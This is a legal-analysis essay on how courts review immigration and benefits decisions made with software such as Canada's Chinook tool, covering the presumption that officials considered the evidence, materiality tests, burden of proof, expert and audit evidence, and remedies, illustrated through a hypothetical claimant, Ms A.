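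The department had hoped for a ruling on whether the official record of a case is complete without Chinook's spreadsheets, which the department did not keep. CILA's *Federal Court of Canada jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision making* notes that the judge left this question for another case. The department said the judgment indicated that using Chinook does not in itself lead to indefensible decisions. Christian (2022), in *Canada Study Permit Litigation*, wrote that the department had wanted judicial approval and never got it. Christian's reading seems more accurate, because a ruling that one officer's decision was reasonable does not show that the tool is safe.

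In *Haghshenas*, a Federal Court case (2023), an Iranian man argued that AI had refused his work permit. The judge found that an officer had made the decision, and held that whether a decision is reasonable does not depend on whether AI was involved. The Federal Court rejected a similar argument in *Raja* (2023). Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, explained that Mr Raja had no evidence that Chinook had caused the officer to miss anything important. They also discuss *Khosravi* (2023), in which the officer's reasons did not respond to a detailed study plan, and the judge found that the officer had not considered the plan adequately. The judge did not blame Chinook, but warned that a decision may be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a truncated view of the application.

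#### Mehrara and the deleted spreadsheets

The Federal Court discusses this most fully in *Mehrara* (2024). Ms Mehrara had run a production business in Iran until the pandemic halted it. She applied to take a master's degree in management in Canada so that she could start another business. The officer wrote that it was unclear why Ms Mehrara would study when she was self-employed and had a business to maintain. Ms Mehrara had already explained this in her study plan. Justice Battista set the decision aside because the officer had not explained why she preferred her own conclusion to this evidence.

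The judge refused to drop the presumption for cases processed with Chinook. Without it, he reasoned, officials would have to list and analyse every piece of evidence. He also thought an applicant could rebut it fairly easily, without the agency's whole file, when the evidence was important, because a court can check whether the reasons discuss that evidence.

Every day, the department deletes all the material that Chinook generates. Justice Battista did not need that material to decide Ms Mehrara's case, but he said that deleting it "may not reflect best practice". He was particularly concerned about cases that, unlike hers, have risk indicators, which are warnings to officers about trends the department has detected.

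In *Juarez Lopez*, the Federal Court (2025) applied the presumption again. The applicant pointed out that the officer's reasons had the same time stamp as the note about using Chinook, and offered this as a sign that nobody had read her file properly. The judge said that a time stamp does not show how long the officer spent on the application. He dismissed the case, partly because her explanation for moving from logistics to fitness training was very vague. Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* suggests that another 2025 case, *Pjetracaj*, may be the start of a rule that applicants need clear evidence of how AI affected a decision.

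Applicants can still rebut the presumption. In *Dhaliwal*, the Federal Court found that an officer had not considered a key piece of evidence that a man had relied on heavily in asking for protection from removal. The judge sent the case to a different decision-maker. As in *Mehrara*, the applicant was helped by a particular piece of important evidence, not by a general complaint about how officers work.

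### Whether the presumption should cover software

*Mehrara* should not settle cases in which software summarises or scores the evidence, because Justice Battista relied on the fact that Chinook, at least in its current form, does not rework the evidence or characterise it for the officer. The Home Office's tool for summarising asylum interviews does rework it, and so does the model that scores Ms A's letter.

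The main justification for the presumption is also weaker for software. Officials would spend a lot of time listing every document they considered, but a program can record its inputs with little effort. Courts can also reasonably assume that most officials try to fulfill their duty to read the file, whereas an agency can measure how often a program loses text. In the earlier retrieval example, the decisive passage never reached the model in 12 of 40 files, so a court that presumed the model had received everything important would have been wrong in 30% of them.

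A court could therefore apply the presumption only when the agency produces the exact input from the applicant's case. If the input contains the letter, the applicant would still have to prove that the model disregarded it. If the agency has deleted the input, the agency would have to prove that the letter arrived, which is not a heavy burden if it keeps proper records. The presumption should not apply to a formula that has no place for text.

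Justice Battista's answer was that the reasons show whether an official considered the evidence, but this depends on how the agency produces the reasons. Ms Mehrara won because the officer's reasons conflicted with her study plan. A language model asked to justify the same refusal could easily have mentioned that her business had closed and found some other fault with the plan. She might then have lost, even if nobody had weighed her evidence.

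### A formula that fell for a different reason

Courts can also strike down a scoring formula without finding that anyone ignored evidence. In *K.W. v Armstrong* (2016), adults with developmental disabilities challenged the formula Idaho used to set their budgets for care under Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. The state had thrown out about two-thirds of its records as unreliable and built the formula from the rest. A federal court ruled that the formula was arbitrary and violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure.

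The claimants' evidence concerned how the state had built and checked the formula, which affected all of them, so they did not need to prove that an official had overlooked anyone's letter. This approach suits a formula that has no input for text, but it depends on American constitutional law and would not help someone whose letter went missing from an otherwise sound system.

### Whether the letter could have changed the result

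Even if Ms A proves that the agency ignored her letter, a court may refuse to help her if the mistake made no difference to the outcome. Lawyers use the term "materiality" for whether a mistake affected the outcome.

In Australia the leading case is *LPDT v Minister for Immigration* (2024), in which a tribunal misapplied a ministerial direction when deciding a man's visa case. The High Court asked whether there was a realistic possibility that the decision could have been different without the error. The applicant does not have to show that it would have been different, and the court said the threshold is not demanding.

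The test in England and Wales is more favourable to public bodies. Under the Senior Courts Act 1981, as amended in 2015, the court must refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome for the applicant would not have been substantially different without the error. It may still grant one for reasons of exceptional public interest.

Canadian judges ask how important the error was to the decision, as in *Ocran*. In one case, an officer misunderstood a business plan under which the applicant would hire full-time employees. The Federal Court set the decision aside, holding that it should not speculate about whether the outcome would have been the same without the error.

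#### Two versions of Ms A's case

How these tests apply to Ms A depends on what went wrong. Suppose first that the agency scored her form at 46 and her neurologist's letter never reached the model. Without the mistake, the same model would have scored the form and the letter together, so the system as built is the right comparison. With the letter, Ms A would usually still get Level 3, but about 16% of runs reach Level 4. An Australian court might accept this as a realistic possibility. An English court would have to decide whether an 84% chance of the same result makes it "highly likely", and the statute gives no percentage. Either court might also object that the chance of a random process favouring Ms A is not a good reason to give her a remedy.

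Now suppose the model received the letter but responded only to its presence, as the test with placebo text suggested. The agency could argue that the letter made no difference, because the system gives Level 3 with or without it. The agency would then be assuming that the system handled the letter lawfully, which Ms A disputes. If the system's treatment of the letter is the error, the court should compare the actual decision with one in which the letter was weighed properly.

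The court cannot award the points itself, because weighing the evidence is the decision-maker's job, but it can ask what a lawful decision-maker might have done. To reach Level 4, Ms A needs at least four points for her falls. If three of ten clinicians would give her that many, Level 4 is a realistic possibility, and it would be hard to call Level 3 highly likely. If only one clinician in 50 would, an English court would probably refuse a remedy, and an Australian court might too.

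The agency may reply that it could rationally have given the falls two points. That would not defeat her claim in Australia, where she only has to show that it could realistically have given four. A better defence would be that legislation fixes the points and allows none for falls, so even a perfect reading of the letter would have left her at Level 3.

### Who has to prove the fault, and with what evidence

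The applicant ordinarily has the burden of proof, but she knows much less about the system than the agency does. Sales suggested that courts could shift the burden if there are signs of a systemic problem, so that the agency has to explain how its system works and what results it produces. He compared this to a 2023 case in which campaigners said they couldn't afford to put up security for the other side's costs. Only they knew who might fund them, and they didn't disclose it, so the court held that they had not proved their point. Courts can also draw an adverse inference when a party could call a witness and chooses not to, as the judges did in *Carrascalao*. A court might reasonably draw the same inference against an agency that could rerun Ms A's case in an afternoon but refuses.

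Whether an applicant has to prove that the whole system is flawed is a difficult question. Sales warned that requiring this would further protect public bodies from challenge. Ms A should not need to prove it if she challenges only her own decision. If she wants the court to stop the agency from using the system, she faces a stricter test, which the UK Supreme Court set out in a 2021 case about a government policy. She would have to show that the policy itself will lead officials to handle a material and identifiable number of cases unlawfully. The court did not want judges to do statistical exercises to decide whether a risk of unfairness was acceptable.

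That test seems to favour challenges to fixed formulas. Suppose the law requires an agency to consider doctors' letters, but its formula has no input for them. Unless an official reads the letters separately, the design shows which cases will go wrong. A model that misses the decisive passage in some long files is harder to challenge as a whole, because nobody can identify the affected cases without the statistics that the court distrusts.

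#### Experts

Courts do not usually admit expert evidence on judicial review. In England it may be relevant if the claimant alleges a serious technical error in the reasoning, and Sales thought challenges to automated decisions would probably qualify. He also expected judges to need cross-examination of experts more often, which would make these cases slower and more expensive.

In *Mehrara*, the applicants submitted a sworn statement of 1,105 pages, including exhibits, from an immigration lawyer who studies Chinook. The government asked the judge to exclude all of it, saying it was argument rather than evidence. He admitted it because it helped him understand the technology, but gave no weight to the many parts that argued about the law. An auditor who writes a report for a court should therefore describe her method and results and leave the legal conclusions to the lawyers.

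The applicants in *Mehrara* had also estimated how much time the officer had for their file. The judge dismissed the estimate because it rested on untested assumptions that the government disputed. The calculation in *Carrascalao* was just as simple, but it used times from the government's own emails.

### What an auditor's tests could add

No court appears to have ruled on whether an experiment with altered text can prove that a system ignored someone's evidence. A judge would first have to decide whether to admit results that did not exist when the agency made its decision. Canadian courts generally exclude new evidence about the merits but make exceptions for technical background and evidence of procedural defects. The results might fall within either exception if the auditor presents them as evidence of how the system handled the letter rather than of what Ms A deserves.

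The table sets out how a court might use different results, and how the agency would probably respond.

| Test result | What it could help to prove | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| The formula has no input for text | The letter could not affect the score directly | An official read it before completing the form, or could change the result |
| The official never opened the letter | She relied on the summary | The summary was accurate and complete |
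| The summary leaves out the falls | She did not know an important fact | The law did not require her to consider it, or she also read the letter |
| Placebo text scores almost as well as the letter | The model responded mainly to the presence of a letter | The content may have had a small effect, which was all it deserved |
| Removing important letters changes no level in 200 files | The fault affects many people | This does not show what happened in Ms A's case |
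| Removing the falls from the letter does not lower the score | The falls did not earn the points that the agency says they did | The official had other reasons for the result |
| Several clinicians would give the falls at least four points | Proper weighing could have led to Level 4 | The agency decides how much weight to give |
| Attribution gives the letter 22% of the score | Very little without other tests | The agency may cite it as proof that it considered the letter |

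Results about the applicant's own file will probably be the most persuasive, because the Canadian cases repeatedly depended on whether the applicant could identify specific evidence that the official had missed. Ms A's strongest case would combine a log showing what the model received, a placebo test on her own letter and independent opinions from clinicians about the falls. The log and the placebo test address whether the system weighed the letter, and the clinicians' opinions address materiality. The results from 200 files would help her argue that the agency should have to explain the system.

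### What the court can order

After a successful challenge, courts usually order a different official to decide again. This works when the first official overlooked something, but a second official who runs the same software on the same file will probably get the same score. Ms A should therefore ask the court to state exactly what the agency did wrong, so that the agency cannot repeat the same process. She would benefit most if someone with the authority to change her level had to read the letter.

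The same system may also have made unlawful decisions about other people, sometimes over many years. Sales noted that judges have said they are willing to enforce the law even if chaos follows, but he had difficulty finding a case in which a court granted a remedy it expected to cause chaos. He suggested orders that give an agency time to repair a generally effective system instead of scrapping it. For letters like Ms A's, the agency could use that time to find applicants in its files who were close to a cut-off and have officials read what they sent.
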